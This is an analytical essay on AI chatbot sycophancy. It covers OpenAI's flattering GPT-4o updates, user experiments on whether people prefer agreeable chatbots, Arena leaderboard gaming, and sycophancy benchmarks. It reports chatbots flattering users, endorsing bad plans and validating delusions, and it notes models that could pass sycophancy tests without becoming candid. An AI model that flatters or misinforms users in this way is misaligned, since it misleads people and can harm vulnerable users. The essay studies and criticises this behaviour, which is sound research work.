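The critics may have noticed what the test users missed because they saw replies written for other people. Someone in an A/B test who sees praise for his own plan may find it reasonable. On X and Reddit, thousands of people saw ChatGPT praise strangers' silly plans, and soon they were competing to get the most ridiculous compliment. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* quotes one user who asked whether he was among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever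 to live. ChatGPT answered that he might be closer to that than he realised. By sharing such replies, users gave ChatGPT something like the mixed audience that can keep a newspaper honest.

This kind of scrutiny catches flattery that looks absurd in a screenshot. It would probably miss a reply in which a chatbot calls a plausible business plan promising and leaves out the main reason it might fail. Nobody shares that reply because it isn't funny, and the person who received it doesn't know that anything is missing.

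The version that OpenAI restored is another reason to doubt the success story. OpenAI said that this version, a late-March update known internally as GG, had "more balanced behavior". But Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was one of the updates he meant. OpenAI did not go back further because GG was better than earlier versions at mathematics, science and coding.

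The complaints therefore led OpenAI to remove the most obvious flattery but leave a milder form in place. It is unclear how much milder it was, because Altman's remark was not a measurement and OpenAI had no release test that could have ranked the versions. Many users may not have minded, since GG had already been the default for about a month without a comparable outcry.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. The April update cannot account for all of them. Altman and other executives began receiving strange emails in March from people who believed ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them, and such conversations continued through the spring and summer. People disagree about whether using the chatbot caused these crises or merely coincided with them, and OpenAI now faces lawsuits over harm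 to users. If sycophancy did contribute, users were mostly exposed to it through versions that caused no public scandal.

### A less flattering model meets its customers

OpenAI went further in August 2025 and replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as "less effusively agreeable". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, although it missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation.

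The reporters link this work to what OpenAI had learned about vulnerable users from sources including the April episode, the emails, and a study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In that study, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study does not show that heavy use caused those outcomes, since lonely or unwell people may use ChatGPT more. The finding was still awkward for OpenAI, which treated frequent use as a sign of success.

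Many customers disliked the new model and called it colder. Some said they had lost a friend, and one told Altman that the upgrade had "killed off someone I have grown to appreciate as a friend". Within days Altman brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) reported that he later admitted the company had handled the launch badly.

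This reaction is weaker evidence of demand for sycophancy than it first appears. OpenAI had taken away a familiar product overnight, which annoys people whatever the product is. It had also changed both the model's tone and its readiness to agree, and most of the reported complaints were about tone. A warm model that disagreed when it should might have pleased many of the same people. Some subscribers also told OpenAI they needed more time to move some work, such as brainstorming, to the new model. The protest therefore shows that making a chatbot less agreeable can provoke a backlash, but not how much of this backlash was about the lost agreement.

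By October, Altman was saying that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again. Users could now choose its personality from a list that included "candid", "quirky" and "friendly". Offering a choice is a sensible way to satisfy people who disagree about tone, but it works less well against sycophancy, because a user who is already sure of his plan has little reason to choose the candid setting.

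The same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange", an internal alert. According to four employees who saw his message, he wrote that OpenAI was facing "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Schechner and colleagues report that OpenAI had also declared a Code Orange about sycophancy in the spring.

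Turley's message shows that a senior manager connected the safer model with weaker growth, but it doesn't prove he was right. Google released a popular image generator a few weeks after GPT-5, and its Gemini app briefly replaced ChatGPT at the top of the app store. TMGM's *OpenAI Misses Its User and Revenue Targets, Casting Doubt on IPO Timeline*, a broker's note, reports a 22.5% fall in average daily usage time since July. Even if that figure is accurate, it doesn't separate users who missed the old personality from users who preferred Google's product.

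In December, Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". He was asking for more of the kind of data that had made GPT-4o both popular and sycophantic. Schechner and colleagues report that he thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of that approach. OpenAI told them it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from becoming too powerful, and that it balanced this feedback against expert review and safety testing.

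### The end of GPT-4o

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and the great majority of use had moved to GPT-5.2. OpenAI also said that requests from users who liked GPT-4o had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had more personality and let users adjust the models' warmth and enthusiasm.

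The 0.1% figure is a poor guide to how many people would have preferred GPT-4o if OpenAI had offered both models to everyone on equal terms. OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers, but the percentage covers everyone who uses ChatGPT. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o. Subscribers also had to pick it over the default, and by then they could get a warmer version of the newer model instead.

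Many of the people still using GPT-4o were devoted to it. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimated the number of remaining users at about 100,000, assuming 100 million daily ChatGPT users, and The Decoder thought it could be several times higher. Some tried to build their own versions through OpenAI's service for developers, where the model was still available. More than 20,000 people signed petitions, one of which demanded "the retirement of Sam Altman, not GPT-4o". One man said GPT-4o had talked him out of suicide. A researcher at Syracuse University found clear emotional attachment in only about 27% of the posts in the campaign to keep the model.

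OpenAI said publicly that it retired GPT-4o because few people still used it. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by The Decoder, OpenAI officials also said in internal meetings that they had found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm and preferred to move users to safer alternatives. The same report credits GPT-4o with large increases in daily users in 2024 and 2025. If the report is accurate, OpenAI gave up a model that had been very good for business, but only after most of its users had moved on.

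As far as the public record shows, no later model has behaved like HH. In September 2026, TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reported complaints that ChatGPT was as sycophantic as ever, but its reporter tried five ways of getting it to flatter or agree with him and came away with a different impression. Five informal trials can rule out behaviour as crude as that of April 2025, but they could easily miss cases where the model leaves out an inconvenient objection.

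Warmer models did not solve OpenAI's commercial problems either. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relayed that ChatGPT had missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and was still struggling with subscriber losses. OpenAI had also missed several monthly sales targets in 2026 after Anthropic gained ground among programmers and businesses. Programmers can often check whether an answer works, so flattery is unlikely to win them back.

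In June 2026, a coalition of state attorneys general asked OpenAI for documents about its activities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI is facing investigation from a group of state attorneys general*), so more of the company's internal records may become public. The most useful would be the A/B results for HH and the versions it beat, broken down by what people were asking about. If HH's advantage in daily return came mainly from conversations about personal plans and relationships, and disappeared in coding, that would be strong evidence that flattery brings users back when they cannot check the advice.

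## Do users choose the more agreeable model? The experiments

OpenAI has not published the A/B results that made HH the winner, so outsiders have had to run their own experiments on whether agreement attracts users. The findings of two large experiments from 2026 seem to conflict, but both are probably right because the experiments compared different things. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that people trusted an approving chatbot more than a disapproving one and were more willing to use it again. They concluded that market forces alone are unlikely to fix the problem. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that making a chatbot more sycophantic than usual made it slightly less popular.

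### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues first collected 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered, mostly on Reddit. They put the same requests to 11 AI models in use in 2025 and checked whether each reply endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. They found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

That figure understates the difference if one reads it as an ordinary percentage. The appendix to an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), gives the counts. Among replies that took a clear side, humans endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models did so between 77% and 94% of the time, with an average of about 87%:

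87% − 39% = 48 percentage points

87% / 39% ≈ 2.2

The models therefore endorsed users more than twice as often as people did. A 49% relative increase over the human rate would have put the models' rate at only 58%.

The number 49 matches the average of three results, one of which is the 48-point gap. The second comes from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers took 2,000 posts in which forum users had blamed the poster, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. One poster had left bags of rubbish hanging on a branch in a park that had no bins. Forum users said visitors should take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable". The third result is a 47% endorsement rate for 6,560 statements about doubtful behaviour, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto university paperwork.

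Only the first result compares humans and models on requests that the researchers had not selected for a particular verdict. The human rate in the second is zero because the researchers chose posts that the forum had condemned, and the third has no human rate.

The scoring also leaves out replies that took no clear side, which were 69% of the human replies and 79% of GPT-4o's. Across all replies, GPT-4o openly endorsed the user's action 19% of the time, compared with 12% for humans. The gap in open disapproval was larger, at 19% for humans and 2% for GPT-4o. The human replies came from strangers on Reddit, who may be harsher than a good advisor would be.

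Models from competing companies also varied a great deal, so competition had not pushed them all to the same level of agreeableness. On the statements about doubtful behaviour, Gemini endorsed the user in 25% of the replies that took a side, Claude in 29%, GPT-5 in 57% and GPT-4o in 67%.

### Approval against condemnation

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants to see how such replies affect people. In the first two, people imagined themselves in a dispute taken from the Reddit forum. In one dispute, someone announces a pregnancy to their parents at a family Christmas, and the news reaches a sister-in-law who had a miscarriage three weeks earlier. Participants read either a reply that cleared them of blame or one that agreed with the forum that they were in the wrong. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with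 a chatbot over eight rounds.

The table shows the estimated effect of approving replies compared with disapproving ones, in points on seven-point scales.

| Participants' ratings | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Own dispute, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
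| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the advisor's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the advisor's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, approving replies lowered people's willingness to repair the conflict by about 10% and raised their stated likelihood of returning by about 13%. When writing to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones. A warmer tone did not significantly change how far the replies swayed people. In the second experiment, participants who were told that a human had written the reply rated it higher than those who were told an AI had, but it swayed them no more.

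These results show that approval can be both harmful and popular. They are weaker evidence that candour would lose customers, because the disapproving chatbot in the live chat behaved unlike any model on the market. According to the prompts in the earlier version, the researchers told it to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and told the approving chatbot to treat them as reasonable and justified. The approving chatbot endorsed users about as often as ordinary commercial models did.

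The researchers had also asked for conflicts in which either side might be right. A chatbot instructed to condemn will often be unfair in such cases, and people have good reason to rate an unfair advisor lower. A candid chatbot would have criticized some participants and reassured others. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and report that people often took neutral replies as approval.

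The imagined disputes are a better test of candour because the disapproving replies matched the forum's verdict. Participants still preferred the approving replies, though they were judging advice about someone else's quarrel.

One result from the live chat is encouraging for a company that wants to be more candid. After eight rounds with the condemning chatbot, which was instructed to find them at fault, people still rated their likelihood of returning above the midpoint of the scale on average. Their average must have been about 4.7 out of 7 if 0.61 points is a 13% increase.

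### More agreement than usual

Conlon and Schwardmann made an ordinary chatbot more agreeable. Their 1,510 participants each completed ten of 30 decision tasks, such as estimating a tax bill, dividing money between savings and a stock fund, or deciding how much to give a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either without a chat, after talking to a chatbot designed to resemble ChatGPT, or after talking to the same chatbot with one extra instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning and their reasons.

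The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic by the researchers' measure. Of the arguments it raised, 62% supported the user's leaning and 38% opposed it. In a survey about the experiment, 82% of the 249 researchers who responded predicted that this imbalance would push people further in the direction they already favoured.

The opposite happened. Without a chat, people who leaned towards a higher number ended up choosing about 1.03 standard deviations more than people who leaned towards a lower one. (A standard deviation measures how widely choices are spread.) The ordinary chatbot moved the first group down by 0.113 and the second group up by 0.103:

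change in the gap = −0.113 − 0.103 ≈ −0.22

This closed about a fifth of the gap. On tasks with a correct answer, the chat also reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann think this happened because a lopsided advisor can still be informative. Someone who leans one way has probably already thought of the arguments for that side, so the few opposing arguments may affect them more than the many supporting ones.

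Extra sycophancy removed most of this benefit. The more agreeable version, with 77% of its arguments on the user's side, narrowed the gap by only 0.03 standard deviations, a change that could easily be due to chance. It also raised people's confidence in their decisions more than the ordinary version did, but apparently improved their accuracy less.

Participants did not prefer the more agreeable version, despite the extra confidence. They rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. After each chat, they could ask for the same chatbot or a different one for a future task, and the researchers carried out one of these choices for 1% of participants. Participants chose the same chatbot about 65% of the time, and the extra sycophancy lowered this by 1.5 percentage points.

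The 1.5-point drop could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 points to just above zero, but that interval rules out a large gain in popularity from the extra agreement. The quality of the underlying model mattered more. Half the chats used GPT-4o and half used the newer GPT-5.2, and people were 5.6 points more likely to keep GPT-5.2.

Conlon and Schwardmann then sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies and counted the supporting and opposing arguments in each first reply. Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments, but all were less sycophantic than the more agreeable version, and about 65% were less sycophantic than the ordinary one. The earliest models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones. Since 2024 sycophancy has risen slightly, but the trend is not statistically significant. At that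 pace, models would take ten years to reach the level of the more agreeable version.

If more agreement always attracted more users, competing companies would probably have increased it by more than this. However, the study replaced each company's instructions with its own and counted only first replies to questions about economic decisions. A model could have become more indulgent about family quarrels, or over a long conversation in which it had a memory of the user, without affecting this measure. The trend could also be flat because companies became more careful after the HH episode, even if more agreement would have attracted more users.

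### A preferred amount of agreement

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the amount of agreement that users like best. Mullainathan and Shleifer's model of newspapers also has such a best amount, because its readers dislike slant as well as unwelcome news. In the earlier example, a reader expects growth of 4% when the data indicate 1%. Setting both dislikes to the same strength gives the reader's dissatisfaction with four possible stories:

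growth of 3%: 2² + 1² = 5

growth of 2.5%: 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5

growth of 1%: 0² + 3² = 9

a fall of 1%: 2² + 5² = 29

In each line, the first square is the loss from departing from the facts, and the second is the loss from departing from the reader's belief. A story rosier than the reader's favourite, at 3% instead of 2.5%, lowers satisfaction a little, much as extra sycophancy did in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. A story gloomier than the facts lowers it a great deal, and the condemning chatbot in the live chat was closer to that. Neither experiment offered people the candid 1% story, so neither shows how much a company would lose by being candid.

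Conlon and Schwardmann's results also fit the more hopeful possibility that ordinary chatbots are already more agreeable than people like, at least for decisions about money. A less agreeable version might have done better than both of theirs, but they did not test one.

The subject matter probably also explains some of the disagreement. A hypothetical taxpayer's bill has little to do with anyone's self-image, and participants had formed their leaning only moments before. People asking about a quarrel with their sister hold firmer views and have more to lose by being wrong. Many of the economic tasks also paid a bonus for good decisions, which gave participants a reason to value accuracy, while participants in the live chat earned nothing for judging the conflict fairly. Conlon and Schwardmann themselves warn that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identity or ego is involved.

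The two studies also measured demand differently. Cheng and colleagues asked people how likely they were to return, which committed them to nothing. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants made a choice that had a 1% chance of affecting one short chat, which is still a weak incentive. This difference alone seems unlikely to reverse the result.

The choice of comparison matters even when the subject is personal conflict. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues compared an affirming chatbot with a neutral one. After one conversation, the affirming chatbot had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, but the two sets are similar enough to suggest that some of the large effects in their live chat came from the comparison chatbot's condemnation.

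### When a neutral chatbot is on offer

Ibrahim and colleagues also came closer to testing whether a candid chatbot can attract users who could choose an agreeable one. They had 500 people describe a personal situation and discuss it briefly with three unlabelled chatbots, one affirming, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% of participants picked the affirming one, compared with the third expected by chance.

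This is the best evidence so far that people choose an agreeable chatbot when they can compare it with a more balanced one, but the experiment had limitations. The researchers instructed the agreeable chatbot to affirm users, so it may have been more agreeable than an ordinary product. They also had a model strip any remaining validation from the neutral chatbot's replies, which may have made them colder as well as less agreeable. People had only three exchanges with each chatbot, which gave them little time to find out whose advice was better.

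The other 45% chose the neutral or the challenging chatbot, so there seems to be a substantial market for less agreeable advice. A company could satisfy most people by offering all three, but if it used such a test to pick one model for everyone, it would release the affirming one.

People who preferred the affirming chatbot tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Their preference looks more like a taste for agreement than a mistaken belief about quality, so published accuracy figures might not change many of these choices.

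Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found a similar preference in politics. In three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics, including gun control and abortion, people consistently chose chatbots that validated their views over chatbots that challenged them. Brief conversations with a validating chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, and conversations with a challenging one did the reverse. However, as in the live chat about personal conflicts, the main alternative to a chatbot that agreed with users was one that opposed them. Rathje and colleagues also tested standard models, and Conlon and Schwardmann point out that these had no effect on attitudes.

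### Whether the appeal wears off

Most of these experiments involved a single session, but users might tire of flattery over time. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this over three weeks with 1,364 people, some of whom used no chatbot. The rest had 12 conversations with an affirming, neutral or challenging chatbot. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that uncritical support could do harm.

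People with the affirming chatbot felt more understood than people with the neutral one, and this advantage grew over the three weeks even though the chatbot remembered nothing between conversations. They also found the conversations more helpful throughout and were more inclined to act on the advice. By the end, they were nearly as willing to seek personal advice from the chatbot as from friends and family. The gap in willingness was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than in the neutral group.

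Participants in the affirming group were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions, a drawback that their ratings of the chatbot did not reflect. Their satisfaction averaged 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, although the two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. The difference is small, and the measure was exploratory.

These results weaken the case for OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Ratings collected over three weeks would still have favoured the affirming chatbot, and a company would have had to ask about users' friendships to notice any harm. People may tire of affirmation after several months, but none of these experiments ran that long.

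The three-week study cannot show whether affirmation keeps customers. About 84% of the people with a chatbot completed all 12 conversations, with no significant difference between the three versions. But the researchers paid participants and added a $10 bonus for finishing, so even someone who disliked the chatbot had a reason to return.

### What pleases users and what misleads them

The part of sycophancy that people enjoy may not be the part that distorts their judgment. Rathje and colleagues found that one-sided facts accounted for the chatbots' effect on how extreme and certain people became, while validation accounted for how much people enjoyed the conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann similarly found that the share of arguments on the user's side was the best predictor of a chatbot's effect on decisions, and flattering language was the weakest.

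A chatbot might therefore acknowledge a user's feelings, give both sides of the case and still be popular. Companies would then lose much less business by being candid than Cheng and colleagues fear. The obvious next experiment is to offer people two validating chatbots, only one of which gives both sides, and see which they keep.

It would help if users recognised one-sided advice, but someone can notice that an advisor agrees with him and still think it agrees because he is right. People can recognise sycophancy when asked about it. In an experiment for *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), they rated highly sycophantic chatbots as more sycophantic than less sycophantic ones by 2.3 standard deviations, a very large difference. Yet Rathje and colleagues' participants considered the validating chatbots unbiased and the challenging ones highly biased. In the live chat about personal conflicts,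 people described the chatbot as objective or unbiased in 7% of their written comments when it was told to approve and 8% when it was told to condemn.

Some users do object without prompting. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines posts and comments from a ChatGPT forum on Reddit in the second half of 2025. One user found the constant praise for his questions maddening. Another, who was using ChatGPT to plan a start-up, deliberately proposed weak ideas, and it supported them all. But some people who were isolated or dealing with trauma valued the affirmation and sought it out. Because the study gathered posts by searching for sycophancy, it can't measure how common each attitude is. The posts suggest that people differ in how much agreement they want, which an average across all users can hide.

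### The figures that only companies have

Researchers have planned at least one experiment on whether checking answers changes which ones people prefer. *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, a trial registered for May 2026 by a team from Bocconi University, Stanford University and Sciences Po, has people rate AI answers to multiple-choice questions and varies when they learn the correct answers. If people rate agreeable but wrong answers lower when they learn the correct ones sooner, that would support the theory that outcome feedback restrains sycophancy.

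None of the studies here observed whether people came back to a product in their own time, recommended it or paid for another month, which are the behaviours that companies earn money from. Companies can measure all of this, but they publish little of it. Raphaël Raux, an economist who is running experiments on sycophancy, told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) that developers are not very transparent about how they adjust it or whether the adjustments help.

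An effect too small for Conlon and Schwardmann to detect could still determine which model a company releases. With 10,000 conversations, they could measure the effect of extra sycophancy on choice only to within about 1.6 percentage points either way. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in February 2026, so a change of one percentage point in the share who return each week would be about nine million people.

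A company could settle much of this with an A/B test of versions that differ only in how readily they agree with users, including some less agreeable than the current product. It would need to follow users for several months and compare how many keep using each version and how many pay, with separate results for personal advice and for work that users can check.

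## Leaderboards and public tests of agreement

Outsiders who want to compare advisors lack the companies' usage figures, so they depend on public measurements. The best known is Arena, where anyone can enter a prompt, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and later took the name LMArena. People had cast more than ten million votes by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

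Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, which many reward models also use. On Arena's scale:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^−((score of A − score of B) / 400))

In the week to 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points and the Chinese model Kimi K3 came 22nd with 1488, according to 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese round-up of the ranking. By the formula, voters would prefer Gemini 4 Carbon to Kimi K3 only about 56% of the time, so a habit that pleases voters slightly can move a model up many places.

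Leaderboard places are valuable. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by Chatbot Arena scores.

### A model tuned for the vote

When Meta launched its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of its Maverick model, according to the announcement quoted by Willison. The version of Maverick that people could download was different. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, and The Decoder noted that this version's replies were consistently longer, more heavily formatted and full of emoticons. LMArena said in a statement reprinted by Willison that Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

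The version Meta actually released came 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to a post cited in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Meta replied that it experiments with all sorts of versions. *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, from heise online, notes despite its title that LMArena's rules did not expressly forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled its customised model experimental.

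Style easily sways Arena's voters because they usually wrote the prompt themselves, often can't check the answer, and lose nothing by choosing the wrong one. They also like replies that agree with them on some subjects, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues found for mistaken claims about moral and interpersonal matters. Surge AI reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, the winning reply had made up a quote from Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*. But Surge AI sells its own human evaluations, and many prompts have no right answer.

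### The dispute over private testing

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argued that the problem went beyond one submission. They had examined data on two million contests among 243 models. LMArena let companies test unreleased models under false names and publish only the results they liked. Meta had tested 27 variants in the run-up to Llama 4, and Google had tested ten in early 2025. (Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.)

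Some of the advantage from testing many variants is luck. Suppose a company submits ten equally good variants, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will be about 15 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues showed this effect of chance by submitting the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between.

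LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the difference between those two scores was within the margin of error. That is true, but a company that can publish the higher of two noisy scores still gains from the noise. LMArena had a better case on the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives the simulated gain as about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena said these figures depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much scores vary. Its own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes came in. It also denied favouring large companies, saying its published policy let anyone submit variants.

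LMArena added that any lasting gain must come from a real improvement in the model, and that helping companies find their best model is good. For sycophancy, this is the weakest part of the reply. If one of 27 variants flatters people a little more and voters enjoy it, new votes will confirm its lead, whereas a lead due to luck would shrink with more data. HH won OpenAI's A/B tests in much the same way.

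Companies can also train on data from Arena. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. In their own experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% lifted its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, with no human votes. The experiment still suggests that a model can get much better at this style of contest without improving much at anything else.

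Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 2026), address the Llama 4 problem more directly. A company that wants a score for a model before its public release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. Scores from anonymous testing are preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Companies may still test several variants privately and release the one voters like best.

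### Adjusting votes for style

Arena has tried to separate what a reply contains from how it looks. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the formula behind the scores. In simplified form:

log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + g × (style difference)

For length, the style difference is the gap between the two replies' lengths divided by their total length. The regression estimates g from all the votes, in effect based on whether models do better than usual when their reply is longer.

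For example, suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time, which is a log-odds of about 0.41. A's replies are 300 words long and B's are 100, so the style difference is 200 / 400, or 0.5. If g is 0.6, length explains 0.3 of A's advantage:

0.41 − 0.3 = 0.11

That corresponds to winning about 53% of the time, so most of A's lead came from writing more.

Li and colleagues adjusted for length, headings, bold text and lists, and found that length mattered most. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. The adjustment is imperfect because a longer reply may also be better. LLM Reference, a site that catalogues models, lists the style-controlled ranking as Arena's default view.

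A later analysis by Arena added emojis and tone to the adjustment. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time, equivalent to a lead of about 100 points, more than twice the gap between first and 22nd place in November 2026. Tone did not necessarily cause all of this, since better models may also be more cheerful. After the adjustment, Grok-3 and Meta's experimental Maverick dropped, and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. Arena planned to extend the adjustment to every category, but its *Leaderboard Changelog*, which starts in July 2025, has no entry for it.

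Even a full adjustment for tone would miss much of the problem. Arena used an AI model to classify tone and instructed it to ignore the user's messages, so the classifier cannot detect whether a reply endorses a mistake. A sober paragraph that leaves out the main objection to a business plan counts as neutral. The adjustment would even help such a reply by lowering the scores of more cheerful rivals. Arena could add inappropriate agreement to the formula, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues have already run a grader for it on votes from the site.

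### Testing for sycophancy directly

Researchers have also built tests that measure sycophancy without asking people which reply they prefer. In SycEval, a 2025 test, a model answers a question and a scripted user then disputes the answer at four increasing levels of force. The model fails if it abandons a correct answer.

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tests models on personal advice, where there is often no correct answer for a model to abandon. It uses the same kinds of advice requests and Reddit disputes that Cheng and colleagues later used to compare chatbots with humans. GPT-4o labelled each reply for habits that protect the user's self-image. Averaged over eight models, replies to the advice requests offered emotional validation 76% of the time (22% for humans), used indirect language 87% of the time (20% for humans), and accepted the user's framing of the problem 90%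 of the time (60% for humans).

Some of this is ordinary politeness, and a person with a painful problem may need comfort more than a challenge. A later version of *ELEPHANT* includes a more convincing measure, which presents the same moral conflict to the model from each side. On average, 11 models gave both the wronged party and the party at fault a verdict of "not wrong" in 48% of cases. A model that avoids blaming anyone would also fail this test, but its verdict would be just as useless to the person asking.

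Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model in SycEval and the least sycophantic in ELEPHANT. Both tests may be right, since a model can give in easily on facts and still be blunt about a user's behaviour. Because their results differ, a company can choose the test that suits it, and a customer who wants advice about a quarrel should ignore a ranking based on factual questions.

Results also depend on how people reach the model. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, ran ELEPHANT on ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They tested both the consumer websites and the APIs, which developers use to send requests to a model. The consumer versions were generally more sycophantic. In the most extreme case, the odds of a sycophantic reply were 7.56 times as high, which would turn a rate of 30% into about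 76%. The pattern reversed for DeepSeek on moral conflicts, where it told both sides they were not at fault 43% of the time on its website and 82% through its API.

Klem and Peters cite a review in which 96% of 113 sycophancy studies had tested models mainly through APIs, so most published scores may describe a product that ordinary users never see. The scores also go out of date quickly. All four models in this November 2026 study are older than Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2, which were near the top of Arena's ranking that month.

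### Passing the test without becoming candid

If sycophancy scores began to affect sales, companies would train their models to score better. The easiest way to do well on ELEPHANT might be to make a model cold, because the test penalises comfort and hedging. A newer test, *FIGS* (2026), is designed to measure sycophancy without penalising empathy, and scores whole conversations on two separate scales. The paper compares it with ELEPHANT on replies constructed to vary warmth, delivery and conclusion independently, which is a good way to check whether a test treats coldness as candour. Human raters may also have trouble separating warmth from sycophancy. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, chatbots that people rated as more sycophantic also tended to get higher ratings for empathy.

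Tests based on objections have a similar weakness, since a model can easily pass them by never changing its answer. *FIGS* therefore includes 55 scenarios in which the user presents valid evidence and the model should change its answer. A company could also train its model to resist one specific script. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of SycEval, notes that each existing test uses a fixed number of turns and fixed wording for the objection. It also cites research in which phrasing the user's input as a question instead of a statement substantially changed the measured sycophancy.

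A model can get a low score because it is bad at answering. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) applied ELEPHANT to models at successive stages of training. Many replies from the earliest stage were degenerate, so the paper also reported results for only the coherent replies that addressed the user's situation. A public ranking would need a similar quality check.

### Who would use the scores

Companies advertise their Arena scores, but there seems to be no public case of a buyer, an app store or an employer choosing an AI advisor because of its sycophancy score. After the HH episode, OpenAI promised to test models for sycophancy before releasing them. Those tests could affect OpenAI's own decisions, but customers can't use internal tests to compare products.

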